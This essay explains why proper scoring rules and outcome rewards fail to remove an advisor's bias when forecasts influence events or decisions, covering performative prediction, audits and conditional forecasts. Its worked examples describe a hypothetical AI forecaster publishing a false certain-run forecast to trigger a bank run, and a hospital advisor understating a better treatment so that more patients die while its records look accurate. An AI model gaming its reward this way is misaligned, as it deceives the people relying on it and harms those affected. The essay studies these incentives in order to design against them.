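# Whether rewarding an AI advisor for accurate predictions or good outcomes removes its bias

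## Bias, scoring rules and the ways a report can affect its own reward

Decision-makers often depend on advisors, human or AI, who know more than they do and have interests of their own. A spending department knows how well a programme will run, but it also wants a larger budget. A retailer's shopping assistant knows the products, but the retailer earns more when the customer buys. The advisor's bias is the gap between the decision the advisor wants and the one that is best for the decision-maker, whom economists call the principal.

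Two common remedies for bias are accuracy rewards, which depend on how well the advisor's forecasts match what happens, and outcome rewards, which depend on how good the result is for the principal. Both began as ways of paying human experts, and AI developers now use both in training. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss used to train large language models to predict text is a standard formula for scoring forecasts with the sign reversed. Neither remedy works in every case, mostly because an advisor can often raise its reward by means other than giving good advice.

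### Advice without any reward

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a biased advisor will tell a principal when the message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can check it. In the simplest version, the state of the world is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For example, θ might be the right budget for a programme, as a share of the maximum. The advisor sees θ and sends a message to the principal, who can't see θ and picks an action a after reading the message. The principal's payoff is −(a − θ)², so the principal's ideal action is θ. The advisor's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so the advisor always wants an action higher by b, and both sides know this.

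Fully honest reporting is not stable here. Suppose b is 0.05 and the principal takes every message at face value. An advisor who sees 0.40 will then report 0.45. A principal who expects this will subtract 0.05, so the advisor will report 0.50, and so on. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour given what the other does. They found that in every equilibrium the advisor in effect tells the principal only which of several intervals the state lies in. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.) These vague reports are stable because an advisor who wants to exaggerate must name a higher interval, which usually pushes the action further than the advisor would like.

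*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives how many intervals are possible. The principal answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. An advisor whose state falls on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the border plus b must lie halfway between them. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the first of length L, the lengths sum to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

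For b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the advisor can use at most three. The borders between them fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the principal's three actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case b = 1/10, where only two messages remain and the advisor can convey only whether the state is above or below 0.3. When b is 1/4 or more, no message carries any information, even though both sides still agree that a higher state calls for a higher action.

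These are upper limits. There is also always an equilibrium in which the advisor's reports are uninformative and the principal ignores them. Jain and Roy expect the two to play the most informative equilibrium, since both prefer it.

Most of the harm to the principal comes from the lost information. With b = 1/20 and three messages, the principal's average squared error is about 0.016, against 0.083 with no advice. If the principal had handed the decision to the advisor, the error would have been 0.05 every time, or 0.0025 when squared. The lost information also hurts the advisor, whose average loss in equilibrium, as Blume and colleagues note, is the principal's loss plus b², or about 0.018 here. If the advisor could have committed to honesty before seeing the state, its loss would have been 0.0025. Both sides therefore have a reason to want an arrangement that makes honesty credible.

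Language models do not behave like the advisor in the theory, at least without training on the game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the advisor's role, with the state, the bias and the payoffs in the prompt. The models mostly reported the state plus their bias, so with b = 0.12 and a state of 0.40, the report would be 0.52. A principal who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the advisor nothing. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), their messages at that bias averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. This average excludes one model that too often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some could play strategically, though. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the reasoning models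 named a correct interval in between 20% and 99% of their messages. I would not take much comfort from the models' candour, since nobody had trained them on the payoff in the prompt.

### Paying for forecasts that come true

In that model, nobody ever checks the message. In practice, the facts often become known later, such as whether it rained or whether a borrower repaid. If the principal rewards the advisor by comparing the forecast with what happened, the advisor loses some of the reward by reporting falsely, and the principal does not need to know what the advisor knows. Rewarding accuracy therefore seems to remove the bias.

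The principal needs to choose the reward formula carefully, because a single event cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. The advisor has an incentive to overclaim if its reward equals the probability it gave to whatever happened, even though that formula seems natural. If it believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70%, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 100% instead, its expected reward is 0.70.

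A scoring rule is a formula S(p, i) that gives the score for a forecast p when outcome i occurs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Two strictly proper rules are widely used. The logarithmic score is log p_i, where p_i is the probability the advisor gave to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in an equivalent form in 1950, is 2p_i minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

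Take an advisor who believes that an event has a 70% chance. Under the quadratic score its choices look like this:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A bolder report earns a little more if the event happens and loses a lot if it does not. For yes-or-no events, misreporting lowers the expected reward by 2(r − q)², where r is the report and q the belief, so the loss is zero only when r = q. Reporting 90% with a belief of 70% lowers the expected reward by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

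### Predictable events pay more

Under the quadratic score, an honest advisor has a higher expected score the more certain it is. If it believes an event has probability q, its expected score is q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.50 at even odds, 0.58 at 70% and 0.98 at 99%. This is a convex function of q, lowest at even odds and rising towards 0 and 1.

Every proper scoring rule has a convex curve of this kind, for a reason given in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012). For any fixed report, the expected score changes along a straight line as the belief varies. A report of 50% gives a flat line at 0.50, and a report of 90% gives a line that rises from −0.62 to 0.98 as the belief goes from 0% to 100%. Under a proper rule, the honest report earns the highest expected score available at each belief, so the curve is the upper edge of these lines, and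 the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, in a rigorous version of a result that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971. For any convex curve G with slope G′, a scoring rule that awards G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not is proper, and it is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. At p = 0.7 the quadratic curve has height 0.58 and slope 0.8, which gives the 0.82 and 0.02 in the table. A designer who wants honest forecasts can choose the shape of the curve, but it must be convex.

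Convexity has the benefit of rewarding research. An advisor at even odds that investigates and becomes 99% sure, one way or the other, raises its expected score from 0.50 to 0.98. But an advisor that interferes with the event to make it 99% certain gets the same increase. Even without interference, a weather forecaster's score depends on how predictable the local weather is as well as on skill, so a forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally good one on a stormy coast. Meteorologists correct for this by comparing each forecaster with a reference forecast, such as the local historical average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the usual form of this correction is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is.

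### An advisor who still cares about the decision

Under a proper scoring rule, an advisor who cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly, but a biased advisor also cares about the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

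Suppose the mayor switches to the hall at a 50% chance of rain, and the kickback is worth 0.02 on the scale of the quadratic score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would have to overstate it by 30 points, which lowers the expected score by 0.18, so lying isn't worthwhile. One who believes it is 45% needs to overstate it by only 5 points, which lowers the expected score by 0.005, and will lie. The same incentive exists for every belief between 40% and 50%. If the mayor multiplies the score by a hundred, this range shrinks to one percentage point. It does not disappear, because the quadratic penalty for a small lie is very small, and near the threshold a small lie is enough to change the decision.

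Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which pays the forecaster an amount that combines with her own gain from the decision to form a proper scoring rule. In the example, the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra 0.02 whenever the ceremony is held in the park, and the forecaster would no longer care about the venue. The mayor must know the size of the kickback to do this. Boutilier shows that a mayor who knows it only roughly cannot in general guarantee a truthful report, but can limit how inaccurate the report will be and how much harm it will do. It helps to choose a scoring rule whose curve bends most sharply near the threshold, where lying is most tempting.

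### How a report can affect its own reward

The mayor's forecaster had an interest before any reward was offered, but a reward can also create one. The proof that honest forecasts earn the highest expected score under a proper scoring rule assumes that the forecast does not affect what it predicts. When that assumption fails, an advisor with no prior stake may start steering, which means changing the world, the decision or the measurement to earn a higher reward.

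A report can affect its own reward by influencing the event it forecasts. Publication alone is sometimes enough, as when a forecast of a bank run sends depositors to the bank. Forecasts that change the probability of their own subject are called performative, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to use such forecasts to manipulate the world. In other cases the advisor makes its forecast and then acts to make it come true. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal prediction market, where traders bet on whether a product will launch successfully, may reward sabotage. Because the expected score curve is convex, a forecaster who gives the launch even odds expects a score of 0.50, while one who secretly sabotages it can forecast failure and expect 0.98.

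Shi and colleagues also characterise the proper scoring rules that give no incentive for harmful acts. One way to get such a rule is to use a lopsided curve, with a score of 2p − p² if the launch succeeds and −p² if it fails. This rule is strictly proper, and an honest forecaster who believes the launch will succeed with probability q expects a score of q², which is 0.25 at even odds and 0 if failure is certain. The forecaster no longer gains from sabotage but does gain from making success more likely, so the principal has introduced something close to a reward for outcomes.

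A forecast can also affect its own reward by changing which action the principal takes. A principal who asks for a forecast under each option and then picks one sees only how the chosen option turns out. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an advisor that aims for accuracy then has a reason to push the principal towards the most predictable action. For example, an honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.52 if the principal hires a supplier who delivers on time 60% of the time, and about 0.91 if the principal hires one who is late 95% of the time. The forecaster would score higher if the principal hired the worse supplier, and the principal uses the forecasts to choose.

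The last route is to influence how the outcome is measured. A teacher who forecasts the pass rate and also marks the exams can make the forecast come true without changing what any pupil knows. Rewards for outcomes have the same problem, since the principal bases them on the recorded result. On the other two routes, rewards for outcomes differ from rewards for accuracy. A consultant with shares in the client's project gains by making the project go well and by persuading the client to choose the better plan, and the client presumably wants both. But the consultant gains just as much from accounts that overstate the project's success.

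### What it would mean to remove the bias

The claim that a reward removes an advisor's bias may mean any of three things, and a reward scheme can achieve one without the others.

People who call an advisor unbiased may mean that it honestly reports what it believes. When the forecast can influence the event, Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the advisor's beliefs after the advisor has made it.

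They may mean the best recommendation, one that leads the principal to take the action that is best for the principal. This does not require honesty. If the mayor's forecaster believes 20% and reports 35%, she has misreported, but the ceremony still goes to the park, which is the right choice. The language models that added their bias to the state also misreported, yet a principal who subtracted the bias would choose perfectly. Honesty is also not sufficient, because an honest advisor may know too little.

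Removing bias may also mean that the advisor has no motive to steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with honest forecasts, remark that ideally a very capable AI forecaster would not think about how to influence the world at all. An honest advisor can still steer if several different forecasts would each come true once published, because it can choose what happens by publishing the forecast that scores best. A flat fee removes the motive to steer for the sake of the reward, but it leaves the advisor's original stake in the decision. For example, a department head on a fixed salary who wants a budget 0.05 too high is back in the cheap-talk model, with three messages to choose from.

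## A bank-run forecast that changes what depositors do

Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example to show what a proper scoring rule rewards when a forecast can change the event. If the published probability is p, the true probability of a run becomes

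f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula is invented, but its shape is reasonable because a low forecast leads most depositors to leave their money in the bank and a high one leads most of them to withdraw it. The product in the formula is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these three forecasts are fixed points, meaning they are still correct after publication. Every other forecast is at least slightly wrong once published. For example, publishing 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run, and publishing 80% produces an 82.1% chance.

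Assume that the system knows this formula, earns the quadratic score and cares about nothing else. It has no stake in the bank. Some of its options are:

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The system gets its highest expected score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it does not. Because the announcement makes a run 94.6% likely, its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892, compared with 0.82 for the honest forecast of 10%. The scoring therefore favors a forecast that will probably cause a run and that overstates the run's probability by 5.4 percentage points.

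If p is the published forecast and f is the resulting probability of a run, the expected score is what an honest forecaster would earn, f² + (1 − f)², minus a penalty for misreporting, 2(p − f)². When the system raises its forecast from 90% to 100%, the honest forecaster's score rises from 0.82 to about 0.898, while the penalty is only about 0.006. The system also could not announce a certain run and then correct its forecast, because each correction would change the probability again. After a forecast of 100%, the probability of a run is 94.6%. Publishing that figure would calm some depositors and lower the probability to 92.6%, and further corrections would lower it towards 90%.

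The system's preference for a run depends on the depositors as well as the scoring rule, which scores honest forecasts of 10% and 90% equally. The system prefers a run here because the most alarming forecast leaves a 5.4% chance of a surprise, while the best reassuring forecast leaves 8.2%. With slightly different depositors, the same system and rule would have kept the bank safe. The lopsided score that Shi and colleagues designed against sabotage would help, because announcing a certain run would score nothing if the principal counted "no run" as the success. But the system would still misreport, since its best forecast would be about a 2% chance of a run when the true probability was about 8%.

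### Why the best report is rarely honest

The problem can arise with one fixed point instead of three. Suppose the only honest forecast is 60%, and the true probability moves nine-tenths of the way from 60% to whatever the system publishes. Publishing 100% then makes the event 96% likely and earns an expected score of 0.92, compared with 0.52 for honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some reaction of this kind exists for every strictly proper scoring rule and every honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100%. The expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probability, so it is always higher at some other probability. If the true probability follows the forecast closely enough, the system can gain most of that increase by publishing a forecast that is only slightly wrong.

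Such cases are also typical. A forecast's influence is the number of points by which the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. At the honest forecast of 10%, the bank-run forecast has an influence of 0.4. If the system shades its forecast down to 9%, the true probability falls to about 9.6%, which makes the event more predictable and raises the first part of the score by about 0.006. The penalty for the misreport is less than 0.0001. Boutilier's mayor had the same problem with small lies, because near the truth the gain grows in proportion to the lie, while the penalty grows with its square.

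An honest forecast can therefore be optimal only if its influence is zero at that point or the score curve is flat there, as the quadratic curve is at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this would be a coincidence. If the reaction f is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, without favouring particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and optimal. The theorem does not cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If forecasting a run at 100% made it certain, that forecast would be honest and earn the highest possible score.

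The size of the error depends on three quantities. At the best report,

|p − f(p)| ≤ influence × steepness of the score curve ÷ curvature of the score curve.

Steepness measures how much the system gains from a more predictable event, and curvature measures how much it loses by misreporting. For the quadratic score on a yes-or-no event, steepness divided by curvature equals the distance between the forecast and 50%, so the error is at most half the influence. The logarithmic score has a lower maximum error, about 0.22 times the influence. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by two points, the influence is 0.2, and the best-scoring report is at most 10 points wrong under the quadratic score and about 4.5 points wrong under the logarithmic one.

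A forecast can have a small error and still greatly change the probability of the event. Oesterheld and colleagues also limit the distance between the highest-scoring report and the honest one. This limit is the previous one divided by 1 minus the influence, so it becomes useless as the influence approaches 1. In their example, 80% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. Below 80%, the true probability moves by 0.97 percentage points for every point of forecast. Under the quadratic score, the system would publish 0%, which makes the event 2.4% likely and earns 0.952, while the honest forecast of 80% would earn 0.68. A principal who checked the forecast against events would find it almost perfectly accurate, even though the system had raised its score by making a likely event very unlikely.

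### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues measured these errors in two sets of simulations with the quadratic score. The first covers yes-or-no events where the reaction is a straight line whose slope, which equals the influence, is between 0 and 1. They varied the slope and the fixed point and calculated the system's best report each time. For influences up to 0.5, the worst error equaled the limit. At an influence of 0.2, the worst case is an event whose honest forecast is 87.5%. The system publishes 100%, which makes the event 90% likely, an error of 10 points. At an influence of 0.5, the worst error is 25 points.

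Beyond that, errors shrink because even an extreme forecast nearly fulfills itself, but the system's effect on the world does not shrink. At an influence of 0.8, an event whose honest forecast is 51% becomes about 90% likely after the system announces that the event is certain.

The second set of simulations has five possible outcomes and used 1,000 random linear reactions, of which 52 were dropped because the calculation took more than two minutes. Error was measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities. The average error was about 0.10, equivalent to wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and the middle half of the errors lay between 0.04 and 0.14. The best reports were further from the fixed point than from the true probabilities, at 0.15 on average. Errors tended to be larger when the influence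 was stronger (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41).

These numbers probably overstate the errors to expect from ordinary published forecasts. The reported fitted line implies an average influence of about 0.56 in the most sensitive direction, and few forecasts move events that much. The system also knows exactly how the world will react, but an advisor doesn't need that knowledge to have the incentive. If it is unsure how readers will respond, it can average over the possibilities and treat the average as f. Uncertainty therefore protects the principal only if it reduces the expected influence.

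### Choosing a score that keeps the error small

The error depends on the score curve's steepness divided by its curvature, so a principal can limit the error by choosing a curve where this ratio is tiny everywhere. For two outcomes, a curve proportional to e^(Kp) has a ratio of 1/K at every forecast, so the error can't exceed the influence divided by K. A large enough K makes the error as small as the principal likes.

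The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. To keep the error below one point at an influence of 0.5, K must be 50. The same small misreport then lowers the advisor's score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and about 70 billion times as much at 75% as at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another, and that an AI system trained on such a score might forecast much worse where the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule this accurate has similarly uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

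Under the exponential score, the advisor also prefers some honest forecasts to others. The score's curve rises from 0% to 100%, so the newspaper's system would bring about the run, this time with an almost honest forecast close to 90%. The principal can flip the curve so that it rises towards 0%, and the system will then forecast close to 10%. But to do this, the principal has to know in advance which outcome is bad, and the reward is no longer only for accuracy.

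With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the honest scores form a bowl-shaped surface above it. Contour lines join forecasts with equal honest scores. An advisor can misreport by moving its forecast along a contour, and readers may react in a way that moves the true probabilities towards higher honest scores, where the outcome is more predictable.

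The expected score is the height, at the true probabilities, of the flat plane that touches the bowl at the reported forecast. Where a contour is nearly straight, this plane is almost level in the sideways direction, so the misreport lowers the expected score only slightly. The plane also slopes uphill, so the depositors' reaction raises it. Making the bowl steeper or more curved does not remove the problem, because some contour must go around the middle of the triangle, and some short stretch of it must be nearly straight. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction, which is why the exponential score works in that case.

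The theorem does not establish how large the unavoidable error is. For weak influence, the proof shows it is at least about 0.013 times the influence, or around a tenth of a percentage point when the influence is 0.1. The true minimum could be much larger. A principal who can tolerate an error of a few percentage points might still find a workable score for several outcomes.

### Stable and optimal predictions

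Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. An organisation trains a model on past data and starts using it, people react, and the new data no longer resemble the old. After a concert, for example, a navigation app may send so many drivers down a quick side road that the road jams. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

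The field distinguishes two goals for a model. Risk(θ, D(θ′)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when the organisation uses model θ′. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that arise when the organisation uses θ, which means that θ minimises Risk(·, D(θ)) with the data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if no other model, when used, would have a lower loss on the data that result, which means that θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with the model.

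In the bank-run example, the loss is the quadratic score with its sign reversed. The forecast of 10% is stable because it leads to a 10% chance of a run, and no other forecast scores better against that chance. A forecast of 100% is not stable because it leads to a 94.6% chance, against which a forecast of 94.6% would have scored better. But the forecast of 100% is optimal, because it has a higher expected score than any other forecast when each is scored against the chance it leads to. For any strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

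Kehrenberg and colleagues think the optimum is usually the more desirable goal because it has the lowest loss, though it is harder to find. The newspaper could confirm that a forecast of 10% is stable just by publishing it and seeing what happened, but to confirm that announcing a run is optimal, it would need to know how depositors respond to every possible forecast. Optimality makes sense for a navigation company that wants its predicted driving times to match the real ones and doesn't mind how that match is achieved. For an advisor meant to inform a decision, the optimal forecast is the manipulative one, so Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability. Some training procedures settle on stable forecasts without aiming for a particular one.

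A stable forecast can still be a bad one. The 60% forecast for the bank is honest, but it leaves depositors, regulators and the bank itself with more uncertainty than either of the other two honest forecasts. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that, in the extreme case, a forecaster can pass every test of whether its probabilities match events and still have the highest squared error of any forecaster in the comparison, when each is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts produce.

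There may also be no honest forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read them may act in ways that prove them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered with theorems showing that a correct public forecast exists. The standard theorem of this kind requires that people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

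*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example in which a government orders social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. The wave always comes unless the government orders distancing, which always prevents it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because the wave doesn't come, and any forecast of 50% or below is wrong because it does.

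Perdomo replies to Morgenstern that a forecaster can cope even with jumps by randomising. His method finds random forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and across a chosen list of tests, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. Waves would follow half the time, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who rounded them to the nearest percentage point. But they would be useless, because the forecast is always about 50% and the government's decision settles whether a wave comes.

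### Flat pay with audits

Several proposals try to fix the reward while still aiming for accurate forecasts. Hudson scores two or more advisors against each other in a zero-sum contest, and other designs score the advisor only when its forecast is hidden. Chan instead considers audits. For example, a financial institution that misreports a key figure may have to hand over its documents under subpoena.

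In Chan's main model, an event has an original probability q, and publishing a forecast moves the true probability a fraction α of the way from q to the forecast. The principal may discover a misreport and fine the advisor, and discovery is more likely the further the forecast is from q. No fine, however large, makes the advisor honest under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless q is 0%, 50% or 100%. For small misreports, the expected fine grows with the square of the misreport's size, so it can't outweigh the advisor's gain, which grows in proportion to that size.

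Chan derives the advisor's best report under the quadratic score:

q + α(2q − 1) ÷ (k + 2 − 4α),

where k measures the strength of the audits, and the principal cuts off the result at 0% and 100%. (The formula holds when k is greater than 4α − 2.) Take α = 0.5 and q = 60%, and let the chance of discovery be the square of the misreport. Without a fine, the advisor would publish 100%. If the fine equals the gap between the best and worst possible scores, the best report falls to 65%. With a fine ten times as large, it is 60.5%. The audits shrink the error considerably but never remove it.

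Chan's solution drops the scoring rule and pays a fixed amount for every forecast, with the same audits. The advisor then gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The audits provide its only incentive for honesty, since it minimises the expected fine by reporting q exactly.

The inspector therefore needs a way to learn how far a report is from q, the probability that the event would have had without the forecast's influence. Nobody observes q. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an AI system. Unlike a proper scoring rule, a fixed payment also gives the advisor no reward for finding out more.

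In Chan's second model, a confident forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. If a candidate's original chance of winning is 90%, an advisor who publishes 90% passes the audit, but under Chan's formula the forecast cuts that chance to about 64%. The fixed point, the forecast that would still be right on election day, is about 78%, but an advisor who published it would risk a fine. Audits of this kind therefore also reward the advisor for describing the world as it was before anyone read the forecast. That may help a campaign manager decide how hard to work, but it misleads a reader who wants to know who will win.

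### Conditional forecasts and a score that ignores predictability

Boeken and colleagues have the advisor forecast the outcome of each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, no single probability is correct, but the advisor can correctly say that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them. They call the predicted quantity forecast-invariant, meaning that once we know whether there is distancing, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome.

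For this to work, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the variable the advisor conditions on, and no hidden factor can affect both that variable and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which variables can influence which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if both conditions hold. They concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

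If only the central bank read the forecast, and used it to decide whether to guarantee deposits, the system could forecast the chance of a run with and without a guarantee. But a forecast published in a newspaper also affects the outcome through the choices of thousands of depositors. To separate the forecast from the outcome, the system would have to condition on how many of them withdraw their money, which amounts to conditioning on whether there is a run.

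Even with a good conditioning variable, an ordinary proper score rewards the advisor for pushing people towards the most predictable option, as with the two suppliers. A traffic forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam on a hard-to-forecast road, and nobody will test the claim because every driver will avoid that road. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scores have this weakness in general, even when the quantity being forecast is forecast-invariant.

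The proposed remedy is to remove the part of the score that rewards predictability. If an advisor publishes a probability p and the true probability becomes f, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term, called the divergence, measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and only this term favours one correct forecast over another. An advisor penalised only for divergence would get the best possible score with any forecast that matches the probability it brings about.

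The principal can't observe the divergence because it doesn't know f. But Boeken and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, is enough to give the correct incentive. Their estimate for yes-or-no events needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast for each value of the conditioning variable. With exactly two outcomes, the estimate is the product of the two forecast errors. For example, the newspaper's system might publish the same forecast for two similar banks whose fates don't affect each other. If a run counts as 1 and no run as 0, each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcomes are independent, the average product of the two errors is (p − f) × (p − f), which is the divergence.

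For the two banks, announcing that a run is certain would have an expected penalty of 0.054², or about 0.003, and the honest forecast of 10% would have none, so the system would no longer gain by exaggerating. This score does not require a separating variable as long as some correct forecast exists, so it could work for the newspaper when the conditional question does not.

The need for repeated outcomes is a serious restriction, however. It rules out forecasts of a single election, though not a hospital's use of the same forecast for many patients. Real bank runs are also a problem, because one bank's failure often frightens another's depositors, and the product of the two errors would then partly reflect the link between the banks. The divergence score also gives the system no reason to cause or avoid a run, because honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero.

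## A hospital that chooses a treatment from an advisor's forecasts

A hospital has two treatments for a serious illness. Treatment A saves 50% of patients and treatment B saves 10%, but only the hospital's advisor knows these figures. The hospital asks the advisor for the chance of survival under each treatment, uses the treatment with the higher forecast, and scores the advisor once it knows whether the patient lived. It can score only the forecast for the treatment it used, because nobody learns whether the patient would have survived on the other one.

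Suppose the hospital uses the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms. This score is never above zero, and the advisor does better the closer it gets to zero. Three of the advisor's options are:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment used | Patients saved | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | A | 50% | −0.693 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | −0.325 |
| 50% | 60% | B | 10% | −0.876 |

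An honest advisor's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the advisor instead reports a 5% chance of survival for A and tells the truth about B, the hospital uses B. The advisor's expected score is then 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 = −0.325. The lie cuts its expected penalty by more than half, and 40 more patients in every hundred die. The advisor scores better with B only because 90% of patients given B die, so their outcomes are easier to forecast than the 50-50 outcomes under A.

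The advisor could also get the hospital to use B by overstating its survival rate, as in the last row, but the hospital would then score the false forecast. Lying about the treatment that the hospital won't use is safer, because the hospital never scores that forecast. Its records would show nothing wrong, since 10% of its patients would survive, as the advisor predicted.

The more predictable treatment is sometimes the better one. The logarithmic score rewards an accurate forecast of death as much as one of survival, so the advisor prefers the treatment whose survival rate is further from 50%. With two treatments, that is the worse one whenever their survival rates add up to less than 100%. An advisor comparing routine operations with survival rates of 99% and 95% would recommend the right one, but it could recommend the wrong treatment for a dangerous illness, where survival rates are lower.

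In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in the Covid-19 example, no single forecast can be right. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. If the unit asks for one forecast with extra care and another without, the advisor can get both right. But its expected score is higher if the patient doesn't get the care (−0.325) than if they do (−0.500), so it will claim that the care raises the risk of death.

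### What Othman and Sandholm proved

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, with an example in which the two actions succeed 50% and 25% of the time. They also proved that changing the formula won't help as long as the score is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels on the outcomes doesn't change the score. The logarithmic and quadratic scores are both symmetric. If a principal consults one advisor and always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper. A quasi-strictly proper score guarantees that the advisor does best by leading the principal to the best action and forecasting that action's results honestly. "Quasi" means that the advisor's forecasts for the other actions may be wrong.

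Suppose each patient either survives or dies, and let h(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast for a treatment that saves a share p of patients. An honest advisor gets h for the better treatment, but it can always get h for the worse one by understating the better one so that the hospital chooses the worse. Honesty therefore gives the best score for every pair of treatments only if h never falls as survival rises. But under a symmetric score, h(p) equals h(1 − p), and since h is strictly convex, it falls from 0% to its lowest point at 50%. So when both treatments save at most half of patients, the advisor gets a higher expected score by steering the hospital to the worse one.

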